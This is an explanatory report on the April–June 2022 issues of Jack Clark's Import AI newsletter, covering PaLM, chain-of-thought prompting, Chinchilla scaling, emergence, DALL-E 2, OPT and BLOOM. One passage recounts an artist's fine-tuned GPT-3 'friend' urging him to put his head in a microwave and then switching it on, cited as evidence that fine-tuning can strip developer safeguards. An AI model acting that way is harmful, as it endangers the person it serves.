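# Import AI, April to June 2022: PaLM, DALL-E 2, Gato and open replications

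## The newsletter and its six issues

Jack Clark writes Import AI, a weekly email newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI) research. Each issue summarises new papers, datasets and company announcements, and gives Clark's view of what they could lead to. Clark says he wants to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to many people because he believes wider understanding helps keep society stable through great change.

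Between April and June 2022, Google announced the language model PaLM, OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind announced a general-purpose agent called Gato. Meta and a research collaboration called BigScience worked on copies of OpenAI's GPT-3 that outsiders could study. Clark's issues from those months show how someone inside the industry interpreted such events as they happened, though he barely covered some of them and left others out.

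Clark wrote about distributed systems for The Register, a technology news site, and about neural networks for Bloomberg before becoming policy director of OpenAI. By 2022 he was a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company with a stated focus on safety, and wrote the newsletter alongside that job. *About*, the biography on his website, gives a readership of 70,000 a week, and *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a 2026 profile from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives more than 100,000. Neither figure is for 2022.

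### Format and calendar

Each of the quarter's six issues carries four to six news items. An item opens with a headline and a joking line underneath, runs through a few short paragraphs with labels such as "What they did", and closes with links to the original work. Clark usually gives his judgement near the end, in a paragraph headed "Why this matters". In a three-paragraph item in *Import AI 291*, for example, he describes a collection of 912,568 Hindi legal documents and a model that predicts bail decisions from them with about 78% accuracy. He remarks that nobody should let such a model decide cases by itself, then makes the larger point that most AI datasets are in English or Chinese and speakers of other languages need their own. The figures in this item, as throughout the quarter, come from the researchers, and Clark reported no tests of his own.

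Two regular features follow the news. Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute contributed a guest "AI Ethics Brief" to four of the six issues, all except *Import AI 293* and *Import AI 294*. In *Import AI 290*, Gupta went through 18 proposals for strengthening the European Union's planned AI law, and in *Import AI 295*, Gupta discussed the difficulty of checking an algorithm for unfairness without collecting sensitive data about people. Every issue ends with a very short science fiction story by Clark, normally titled "Tech Tales", and a list of its inspirations. The story in *Import AI 292* is about a father and daughter who make up bedtime stories while an AI system draws the pictures.

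| Issue | Date (2022) | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 5 April | Chinese position paper on very large models; DeepMind's language model Chinchilla; LAION-5B, an open collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs |
| 291 | 11 April | Google's PaLM; Google robots that plan with the help of a language model; launch of the company Conjecture |
| 292 | 25 April | Low-carbon concrete designed with AI; the company Primer's software in the Ukraine war; an artist's experiment with GPT-3; Clark's seat on a US advisory committee |
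| 293 | 2 May | Launch of the company Adept; DeepMind's Flamingo, which answers questions about images; Google's purchase of the AI lab Vicarious |
| 294 | 10 May | A face recognition dataset of 260 million images; OPT, the GPT-3-style model from Meta, which Clark still called Facebook |
| 295 | 20 May | DeepMind's Gato; a dataset of Chinese licence plates; NVIDIA software for simulating factory robots |

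The next issue of the weekly newsletter, *Import AI 296*, came out on 11 July, 52 days after the previous one, so there were no issues in June. Clark gave no reason for the gap in issues 296 to 299. The public argument over whether Google's conversational system LaMDA was sentient began during the gap, in June.

### Language models, with GPT-3 as the example

Most of the systems in this report are language models or use the same methods. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running the model again produces writing. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could initially take in 2,048 tokens at a time.

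The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, also called weights. They start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text, compared with 570 for GPT-3, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3.

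*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes eight versions that OpenAI trained, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparing them shows the effect of size alone, and bigger versions did better. Increasing size alone is the simplest case of scaling, the field's term for improving a model by adding parameters, data and computation.

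Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb puts it at about six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Of the six operations, two go on making the prediction and four on working out the corrections. For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Later in 2022 the chip maker NVIDIA said, as Clark reported, that 1,024 of its A100 processors could train a model with 175 billion parameters in 24 days, ten fewer than before a software update. The formula also shows that a developer with a fixed C can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. DeepMind chose more text for Chinchilla, covered in issue 290.

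One of two ways to get a trained model to do a particular job is to write a prompt, the text for the model to continue. If a user gives GPT-3 three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the fourth translation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this in-context learning, and distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts by how many worked examples they contain. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next user starts from the same model.

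Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters through a second, much shorter round of training on a smaller body of text. Issue 292 has a strange example. The artist Lucas Rizzotto wrote roughly a hundred pages about an imaginary childhood friend, fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, and connected the result to a voice interface and a microwave oven. Rizzotto found the conversations moving until the "friend" asked the artist to put their head in the microwave and, when Rizzotto pretended to, switched it on. Rizzotto's explanation was that the pages implied the friend had been neglected for twenty years. Clark took the episode as a warning that customers who can fine-tune a model may wipe out any controls its developer built into it.

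Rizzotto could do this without having a copy of GPT-3. OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers and sold access through an API, which lets a customer's program send in a prompt and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and a company that controls access can respond to misuse by cutting people off. OpenAI had published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, after releasing smaller versions and seeing no significant misuse.

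Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it, and study its internals, and the developer can't prevent or undo any of this. Clark noted in May 2022 that weights allow a good deal of analysis that an API does not, but that someone may post them on a file-sharing site. The best concrete evidence that an API is safer came later, from OpenAI. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described finding state-backed hackers among the users of its newer models and disrupting their operations, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models themselves. In the same submission, OpenAI credited open weights with helping academic research. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells access to its flagship models through the API and products such as ChatGPT, and money was the first reason it gave in 2020 for choosing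 an API. That interest does not weaken its point about the hackers.

### China, surveillance and Ukraine

The lead item of issue 290 concerned a position paper, *A Roadmap for Big Model*, by a large group of researchers connected with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed institute. Clark thought its contents unremarkable and its list of authors important. Several had built very large models already, and those with posts at Microsoft, New York University and other institutions outside China carried an asterisk explaining that they had done the work at BAAI. He read it as a statement of intent. Shortly before, in *Import AI 288*, Clark had covered a Chinese team that trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters on a domestic supercomputer and tested its software at up to 174 trillion. (Such models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token,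 so the counts do not compare directly with GPT-3's.)

If these researchers built big models, Clark expected the models to spread through Chinese universities and companies more evenly than Western ones, which private firms mostly kept to themselves. That summer Tsinghua University, one of the institutions on the author list, released GLM-130B, which Clark called the best open language model in the world. This fits his forecast fairly well, although a local start-up donated the processors and the state's supercomputers were not used.

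Clark also paid steady attention to surveillance data. WebFace260M, from Tsinghua and partners, holds 260 million images of 4 million people. Cleaning reduces it to 42 million images of 2 million people. The licence-plate dataset in issue 295 has only about 30,000 images, but they came from monitoring cameras in most provinces of mainland China, and he was struck that university researchers could get hold of them.

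The Ukraine item is thinner, with little evidence for its headline that the era of AI warfare had started. Clark reported that engineers at Primer, an American text-analysis software company, had adapted its tools to collect intercepted Russian radio traffic, clean up the sound, transcribe and translate it, and pick out statements of military interest. His sources were a tweet by Primer's chief executive and a Wired article that relied on him too. Neither included any measure of how well the system worked.

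### Conjecture, Adept and the takeoff argument

Conjecture was a new company founded by former members of EleutherAI, the volunteer collective that made most of the widely used open copies of GPT models. It planned to sell products and do research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its backers included the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

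Clark linked the launch to the idea of a takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities climb steeply. He wrote that if the world were at the start of one, we might expect a sudden crop of new organisations, some trying to scale up capabilities and others trying to make them safe, and that exactly this had happened in recent years. He also wrote that the research in the rest of the issue, including PaLM, felt like a meaningful expansion of capability.

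This argument is only half complete. How much the new companies should raise anyone's belief in a takeoff depends on how likely they would be with a takeoff and how likely they would be without one. Clark addressed only the first, and his own reporting suggests that many would appear anyway. In issue 288 he had listed several start-ups by former DeepMind staff, in fields as ordinary as algorithmic trading and industrial control. An investment boom would produce plenty of those without a takeoff. The safety organisations are better evidence, since a boom explains less well why people would found them, though a few rich and worried donors could account for a fair number.

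Four years later, Clark (2026) made a much stronger claim. In *Import AI 477*, he printed a lecture he had given at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok, in which he announced that the singularity, the point at which AI speeds up science beyond what people can easily follow, had begun. His evidence was now work that AI systems had done in mathematics, biology and programming, rather than the number of start-ups.

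Issue 293 covered Adept, a company on the capability side. Its founders included inventors of the Transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, and people who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. They wanted to build a model that would operate ordinary office software on request, for instance to produce a monthly compliance report, and had raised $65 million from the investment firm Greylock and a group of individuals. Clark called it one bet on how to make large models useful. Less than a year later Adept raised another $350 million, which is better evidence of investors' interest than of whether the bet was a good one.

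### Clark's interests

Clark made his most explicit disclosure of the quarter in the item on Adept. In a parenthesis labelled "bias alert", he told readers that he used to work at OpenAI with David Luan, one of the people behind Adept, and liked him.

A week earlier, in issue 292, he had announced his seat on the National AI Advisory Committee, a new body that advises the US President and the National AI Initiative Office. The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed all 27 members to three-year terms after taking nominations from the public, though Clark wrote that he had been "elected". The department listed him under Anthropic. The appointments were announced on 14 April, and Hunter (2022) reported them that day on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research group. Clark told his readers in the first issue he published afterwards, adding that the position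 was part-time and that he would keep his job at Anthropic.

That is the only place in the six issues where he mentioned the job. In the Conjecture item, Clark cited Anthropic as one of three recent examples of new AI companies, as part of the evidence for a possible takeoff, but didn't say that he had co-founded it. He also didn't mention his role when he assessed language models from Google, DeepMind and Meta, although Anthropic was training its own. He was generous about all three, so there is little sign that he ran down competitors. If the job did colour his judgement, it more likely led him to make large models in general seem more important, which helps every company that builds them.

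## April 2022: PaLM and DALL-E 2

Google announced PaLM, the Pathways Language Model, on 4 April 2022. It has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. In the headline of issue 291, Clark called it the world's biggest language model. That is true only among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, because a Chinese model that isn't dense has 1.93 trillion.

### PaLM's training and test scores

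Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and program code. The company's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), puts the share of languages other than English at 22% and that of code at 5%.

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips, in two clusters. Each cluster held a complete copy of the model, split across its chips, and processed different text. Pathways, the software PaLM is named after, coordinated the chips. In a system this large, chips lose a lot of time waiting for one another's results. Google reported using 57.8% of the chips' theoretical computing capacity, the highest figure until then for a language model of this size. Part of this efficiency came from redesigning the Transformer so that two parts of each layer could run in parallel.

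PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard English tests when given a few worked examples in the prompt. It also matched a version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, despite training on a fiftieth as much Python code.

BIG-bench is a deliberately difficult collection of more than 150 tasks, such as telling causes from effects or guessing a film from emoji. On the 58 tasks that DeepMind had already tested its models Gopher and Chinchilla on, PaLM scored higher than both models and higher than the average person who attempted the same tasks. Its average score also rose in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, from which Google inferred that the benefits of scale had "not yet plateaued". Clark quoted this and concluded that nobody knew where the limits were. He didn't mention that, on such a line, each equal gain in score requires a larger increase in model size than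 the last. If going from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters adds a certain number of points, adding the same number again takes about 480 billion.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

GSM8K is a benchmark of several thousand mathematics problems for schoolchildren. PaLM solved 17.9% of them when it had to answer immediately, even with eight solved examples in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the working to each of those examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on PaLM and four other families of models.

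The illustration of chain-of-thought prompting uses a solved problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives the question and then only the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt also includes the working: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 after the ordinary prompt. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it follows the example's style of working, computes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer.

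| PaLM version | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The smallest version did not benefit from the method. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion-parameter version multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest first converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8. Wei and colleagues wrote that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters, although by their own figures it tripled the 62-billion-parameter version's score.

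Google reported that PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K. Wei and colleagues got 58.6% when they used a calculator program to redo the arithmetic, so Google's figure probably also relies on a calculator. The previous record, 55%, was set by a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on 7,500 GSM8K problems and combined with a calculator and a second model that checked answers. Children aged 9 to 12 average 60%.

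Clark equated chain of thought with reasoning. In his example, a model asked how many apples a door can eat replies "zero, because doors do not eat things" and not just "zero". The explanation comes too late in this example. A language model writes from left to right, so it has already given its answer when it reaches "because". When Wei and colleagues put the working after the answer, scores were about the same as with no working at all. They also had the model print a row of dots before answering, to see whether extra computation alone would help, and it didn't. The steps have to be written in words before the answer. Wei and colleagues left open whether these steps match what the network computes internally.

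### Chinchilla and PaLM's shortage of data

Clark praised PaLM but thought a model like it could be even more powerful if trained on substantially more text, because DeepMind had just shown with Chinchilla that developers were training their models on too little.

The Chinchilla paper is about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. Earlier work had recommended spending most of any increase on size: with ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and give it 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to check this. In one experiment they fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Within a budget, small models did badly because they had too few parameters and large ones because the compute ran out before they had read enough. The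 best size lay in between. In another analysis they fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third as the number of tokens D grows. Once one of these two terms is small, compute reduces the loss more if it is used to shrink the other. All the methods of analysis pointed to raising N and D in roughly equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the older advice largely to the use of one fixed training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

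DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute it had used for Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

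Chinchilla's ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, became a rule of thumb, and it allows a check on Clark's caveat. PaLM read 1.4 tokens per parameter. By the usual approximation its compute was

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Setting D to 20 × N turns the formula into C ≈ 120 × N². Solving for N gives about 145 billion parameters, and 20 times that is 2.9 trillion tokens. PaLM's budget falls between those that Hoffmann and colleagues projected for models of 67 billion and 175 billion parameters, and interpolating gives around 140 billion.

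So Clark was right that PaLM lacked data, but keeping all 540 billion parameters and training on 20 tokens for each would take 10.8 trillion tokens and about fourteen times the compute. With the compute it had, Google could probably have made a better model by training one roughly a quarter of the size on more data. It could hardly have known this, as the Chinchilla paper came out only days before PaLM. PaLM's wins over Chinchilla don't count against this, since Google used more than four times as much compute. A better reason for caution is that the largest of the 400 models had about 16 billion parameters, and DeepMind had only one pair to compare at full scale. Hoffmann and colleagues did see signs of a bend in the curve, which if anything would make the ideal model even smaller.

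In issue 290, Clark predicted that the finding would change how most developers train large models, and it did. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run.

### Whether the jumps in ability are real

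Under the label "Discontinuous capability jumps", Clark wrote that scaling up language models causes abilities nobody had anticipated to appear suddenly. For PaLM he named reasoning, inference and reading comprehension. Google reported better scores in these areas than older models had, but a better score isn't by itself a discontinuity. The mathematics result isn't clearly one either, because the three chain-of-thought scores in the table lie almost exactly on a straight line against the logarithm of model size.

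*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) provided a better case two months later. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example that depends on PaLM is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, and OpenAI's researchers had suspected that GPT-3's design was to blame. But PaLM, which has the same basic design, scored clearly above chance at 540 billion parameters.

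*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made the main objection, arguing that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the grader accepts only a perfect one. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). At 70% per digit it succeeds 17% of the time, and at 90%, 59%. Accuracy per digit has improved steadily, but a graph of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers rescored addition problems by how much of the answer was correct, the sudden jump became a gradual climb. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

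That "only" is too strong. Part of the point was already in the emergence paper, which found that on six BIG-bench tasks, the larger of two small models assigned more probability to the right answer even when both scored near zero. But long answers can't explain a jump on a multiple-choice test, where the model has to get just one choice right. Accuracy can still hide gradual improvement there, because a question counts as wrong until the correct option becomes the most probable, so the fair test is to look at the probabilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this for MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Performance stayed flat until the model's training loss fell below a certain level and then improved, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct option or a standard score for prediction error. *Emergent Abilities in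 Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which performance still jumps when graders give partial credit, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation.

More recent work has compared individual training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting parameters. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned the skill and models that hadn't, even under a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the small models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to, usually earlier in training.

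Within a training run, the probability of the correct number stayed close to zero, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model. At the same point, some of the network's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on, began selecting the relevant tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the missing ability. This is direct evidence of an abrupt change inside the model, which no choice of metric could produce. However, PaLM is over a thousand times larger than the biggest model they used.

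As of late 2026, metrics explain some reported jumps but not others, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Clark's phrase therefore fits individual skills better than overall ability, which rises smoothly as many small leaps average out. Chance also weakens the evidence from PaLM itself, because a company can normally afford to train a model of that size only once. A jump between two versions on a single task may partly reflect a lucky start.

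### From a caption to a picture

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced the same month, produces images from written descriptions. It builds on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model with two halves, one for images and one for text. Each half turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. CLIP was trained on captioned images to place the embeddings of matching images and captions close together and those of mismatched ones far apart.

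Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, call their design unCLIP, because it runs CLIP's image half in reverse. Most of the work falls to diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to images and have a network learn to remove it. The finished network can then start from pure noise and clean it up step by step until it has a new image. DALL-E 2 proceeds as follows:

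1. CLIP's text half turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. A network called the prior takes the caption and its embedding and generates an image embedding, a position where a fitting picture might lie. It makes two candidates and keeps the one closer to the text embedding.
3. The decoder, a diffusion model, draws an image of 64 × 64 pixels to match the image embedding.
4. Two further diffusion models enlarge it, first to 256 × 256 pixels and then to 1,024 × 1,024.

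The probability of a picture x given a caption y is P(x|y) = P(x|z, y) × P(z|y), where z is the image embedding. The prior supplies P(z|y), and the decoder supplies P(x|z, y).

The prior may look unnecessary, since CLIP puts captions and matching images close together anyway. Ramesh and colleagues tried handing the text embedding directly to the decoder. The pictures were reasonable but clearly worse, with an FID of 16.55 against 7.99 for a small version of the full system. (FID measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better.)

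OpenAI also asked people to compare DALL-E 2's research version with GLIDE, its previous image generator, which doesn't use an intermediate CLIP embedding. People picked which of two images was more realistic or better matched a caption. They also picked the more varied of two grids of sixteen images each.

| Quality | How often people preferred the new system to GLIDE |
|---|---|
| Realism | 48.9% (± 3.1) |
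| Match with the caption | 45.3% (± 3.0) |
| Variety | 70.5% (± 2.8) |

The new system was about as realistic as GLIDE, slightly worse at following instructions and much more varied. The variety comes from the embedding. Image generators use a technique called guidance, which makes a picture match its description more closely. In GLIDE, stronger guidance makes all the pictures for a caption look alike. In the new system, the prior has already fixed each picture's content in the embedding, so stronger guidance improves the lighting and detail without making the pictures more alike.

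### Red cubes, blue cubes and word order

Given the caption "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 often put the colours on the wrong cubes, and did so more than GLIDE. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a CLIP embedding captures which objects and colours are present but not which colour belongs to which object. To check, they encoded real pictures with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them, and the redrawn versions also mixed up colours and sizes. They had also given the decoder direct access to the caption, hoping to fix the problem, but this had little effect. Lettering on signs came out garbled too, possibly for a related reason.

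A test that Clark covered in issue 292 supports their suspicion. Winoground, from Hugging Face, Facebook and two universities, requires a model to match two images with two captions that contain exactly the same words in a different order. People scored 89.5 when choosing captions and 88.5 when choosing images. Models typically scored about 30 on captions and 15 or less on images, where guessing would give 25 because both choices in a pair must be right. A model that largely ignores word order will place "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" at nearly the same position, so a generator that relies on that position has little information about which cube goes on top. CLIP's training does little to correct this because it seldom involves separating two captions that contain the same words, and a list of what is in the picture is usually enough to find the right caption.

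Clark called these models "hella dumb" and noted how far they were from human scores. He didn't connect the result with DALL-E 2, though he listed the system in the same issue among the inspirations for the bedtime story. That half-line was the only mention of DALL-E 2, one of the best-known AI releases of the year, in the quarter's six issues.

Ramesh and colleagues cite the CLIP paper, which Clark co-authored while at OpenAI, so lack of familiarity can't have been the reason. In issue 290 he had credited the boom in AI art to "models like CLIP" without telling readers that he was a co-author of the CLIP paper.

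### Stable Diffusion and the later history

OpenAI didn't release DALL-E 2's weights. It started with a limited preview, kept filters on what people could request, and by July was charging for images. Clark did not discuss the system until *Import AI 298* on 25 July (Clark, 2022), after the artist and game developer David OReilly had called it a scam. OReilly complained that OpenAI had collected a century of human artistic effort and was selling it back to people.

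Clark compared this with early objections to sampling in music. He suspected that people were really objecting to companies selling such models, and that the reaction would be "radically different" if DALL-E 2 were a free public service. The comparison doesn't answer OReilly's point about payment, since musicians often have to pay for the samples they use. Within a month, Stability.ai gave academics the weights of Stable Diffusion, a comparable image generator, and soon afterwards released them publicly. Artists still objected, and in January 2023 three of them sued the company. The release came close to testing Clark's idea about free access, but Stability.ai was a company, so the reaction to a true public service remains untested.

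In *Import AI 300*, Clark presented Stable Diffusion as a natural consequence of other developers' restrictions, since someone will build an unrestricted model if the existing ones limit what people can do. The restrictions surely helped Stable Diffusion find users, but they explain its existence less well, because Robin Rombach and colleagues had developed and published the underlying method before DALL-E 2 came out. Ramesh and colleagues cite their work.

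Open data mattered at least as much. Stability.ai trained the model for a month on 4,000 NVIDIA A100 processors, using the more attractive pictures from LAION-5B, the set of image-text pairs covered in issue 290. Clark wrote in that issue that the dataset would make it easier for people to build image generators, one of his best predictions of the quarter. LAION's creators had used CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model, to discard pairs in which the text didn't fit the image, so OpenAI's work helped to produce DALL-E 2's main free competitor. LAION's creators had also advised against using the data for finished commercial products.

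Both of April's systems were soon superseded. Google used PaLM in its experimental kitchen robots, where it made half as many errors as a smaller model, and began offering it to outside developers in 2023. Google introduced PaLM 2 that May and moved on to the Gemini family in December. OpenAI followed DALL-E 2 with DALL-E 3 in 2023, and in March 2025 switched image generation in ChatGPT to GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images together.

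## May 2022: open copies of GPT-3, and Gato

On 3 May 2022, Meta announced OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers), a family of language models in nine sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is a deliberate copy of GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers outside a few companies could not study how such models work because they had no access to the weights. Meta kept most of GPT-3's design settings, partly to make training less likely to fail.

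### OPT's logbook

Meta trained the largest version on 992 NVIDIA A100 processors, each of which performed up to 147 trillion operations a second. The run took about as many operations as GPT-3's, roughly 3.15 × 10²³. At full speed, the processors would have needed

3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.2 million seconds, or 25 days.

Training took about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and the team estimated that the run restarted automatically at least 70 times. The team had to take over 100 machines out of service.

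Training also broke down repeatedly, with the loss shooting up when it should have fallen steadily. The team then went back to an earlier saved version of the model, lowered the learning rate (which controls how much each step changes the parameters) and carried on. At one point they switched to a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back.

Developers usually leave such improvisations out of their papers, probably because they can't afford to repeat a run to find out which ones mattered. Meta published the team's logbook, which Clark called the coolest part of the release. The logbook was probably more useful than the weights to anyone hoping to build a large model.

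OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tests and did worse on three. On the other three, scores varied erratically with model size, probably because the tests were tiny (one had 56 questions). With worked examples in the prompt, OPT scored slightly below GPT-3 on average. It produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or PaLM but was better at recognising hate speech, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training data caused both. It was also poor at following instructions, and tended to respond to a request by writing a conversation that opened with it.

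### Who could get the weights

In issue 294, Clark wrote that Meta would send the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model to researchers who applied through a form. He seems to have combined two arrangements. Only the 175-billion-parameter model required an application, which was open to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Meta released the versions with up to 66 billion parameters without an application, and the 30-billion one was probably the largest of these available when Clark wrote. A non-commercial licence covered every size.

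Clark joked under the headline that Facebook likes to "fling stuff onto the internet". That describes the smaller models better than the largest, OPT-175B. The Chinese developers of GLM-130B reported that Meta had not approved applications for OPT-175B for months.

Clark judged the release to be a direct reaction to companies that sold or restricted access to their models, and the reasons Meta's researchers gave support him. For the pattern behind the release, he referred readers to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which he had written with colleagues at Anthropic. The paper argues that developers can predict how far extra compute will reduce a model's overall loss, which makes large models a safer investment, but can't predict which abilities a model will gain. GPT-3 models with under 6 billion parameters add three-digit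 numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 80% for the full model.

Ganguli and colleagues expected money, scientific interest and prestige to lead to more such models, and described a growing gap between industry and universities. Their account explains why academics felt shut out, but it explains less well why a company as rich as Meta would give a model away, unless prestige was the main motive.

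Clark warned that someone might post OPT-175B's weights on a file-sharing site. This happened instead to Meta's next major language model, LLaMA. Meta offered LLaMA, which came in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. OPT-175B was a less attractive target because running it normally took a server with eight high-end processors, whereas hobbyists soon had the smallest LLaMA working on home computers.

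The leak is strong evidence that requiring people to apply for access can't stop a model that many people want from spreading. It is weaker evidence that the spread is dangerous, because the most visible result was a burst of work by hobbyists and academics. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for download and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

### BLOOM and its 46 languages

In the same item, Clark noted that BigScience was still training its own model, whose difficulties he had covered in issue 279. The model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters.

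BigScience began with a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. The company Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing started the project, and more than 1,200 people eventually registered. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that hundreds of them contributed to what the project released. Participants split into 30 working groups, which dealt with law and data rights as well as engineering.

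Early trials with 104 billion parameters had collapsed beyond recovery. The team blamed a number format that could not hold very large values, and switching to one with a wider range solved the problem. The final run used 384 A100s for three and a half months and ran much more smoothly than Meta's. One or two processors failed each week, spare machines took over, and the loss spiked only once. BLOOM used more electricity than OPT (433 megawatt-hours against 324) but caused about a third of the emissions, because France gets most of its power from nuclear plants.

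BLOOM's training data covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The project started with eight of the most widely spoken languages, and any three fluent participants could add another if they agreed to choose its sources. The resulting mix is very uneven. English makes up 30% of the data, while 21 African languages of the Niger-Congo family together make up less than 0.03%. On a standard measure of translation quality, BLOOM scored 45.6 when translating into English from French and 37.4 from Swahili, but only 4.1 from Yoruba, even though Yoruba was in the training data.

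Meta had restricted who could have its largest model, but BigScience let anyone download BLOOM for free under a licence that prohibits 13 kinds of use. The terms also cover fine-tuned versions and models that others train on BLOOM's output. Nothing in the software enforces the licence, so compliance depends on users' honesty and the courts.

### How the copies compared

The best independent comparison comes from HELM, a Stanford University test suite whose results Le Scao and colleagues reprint. BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, but less accurate than OPT and a newer GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. HELM used only English tasks, which put BLOOM at a disadvantage.

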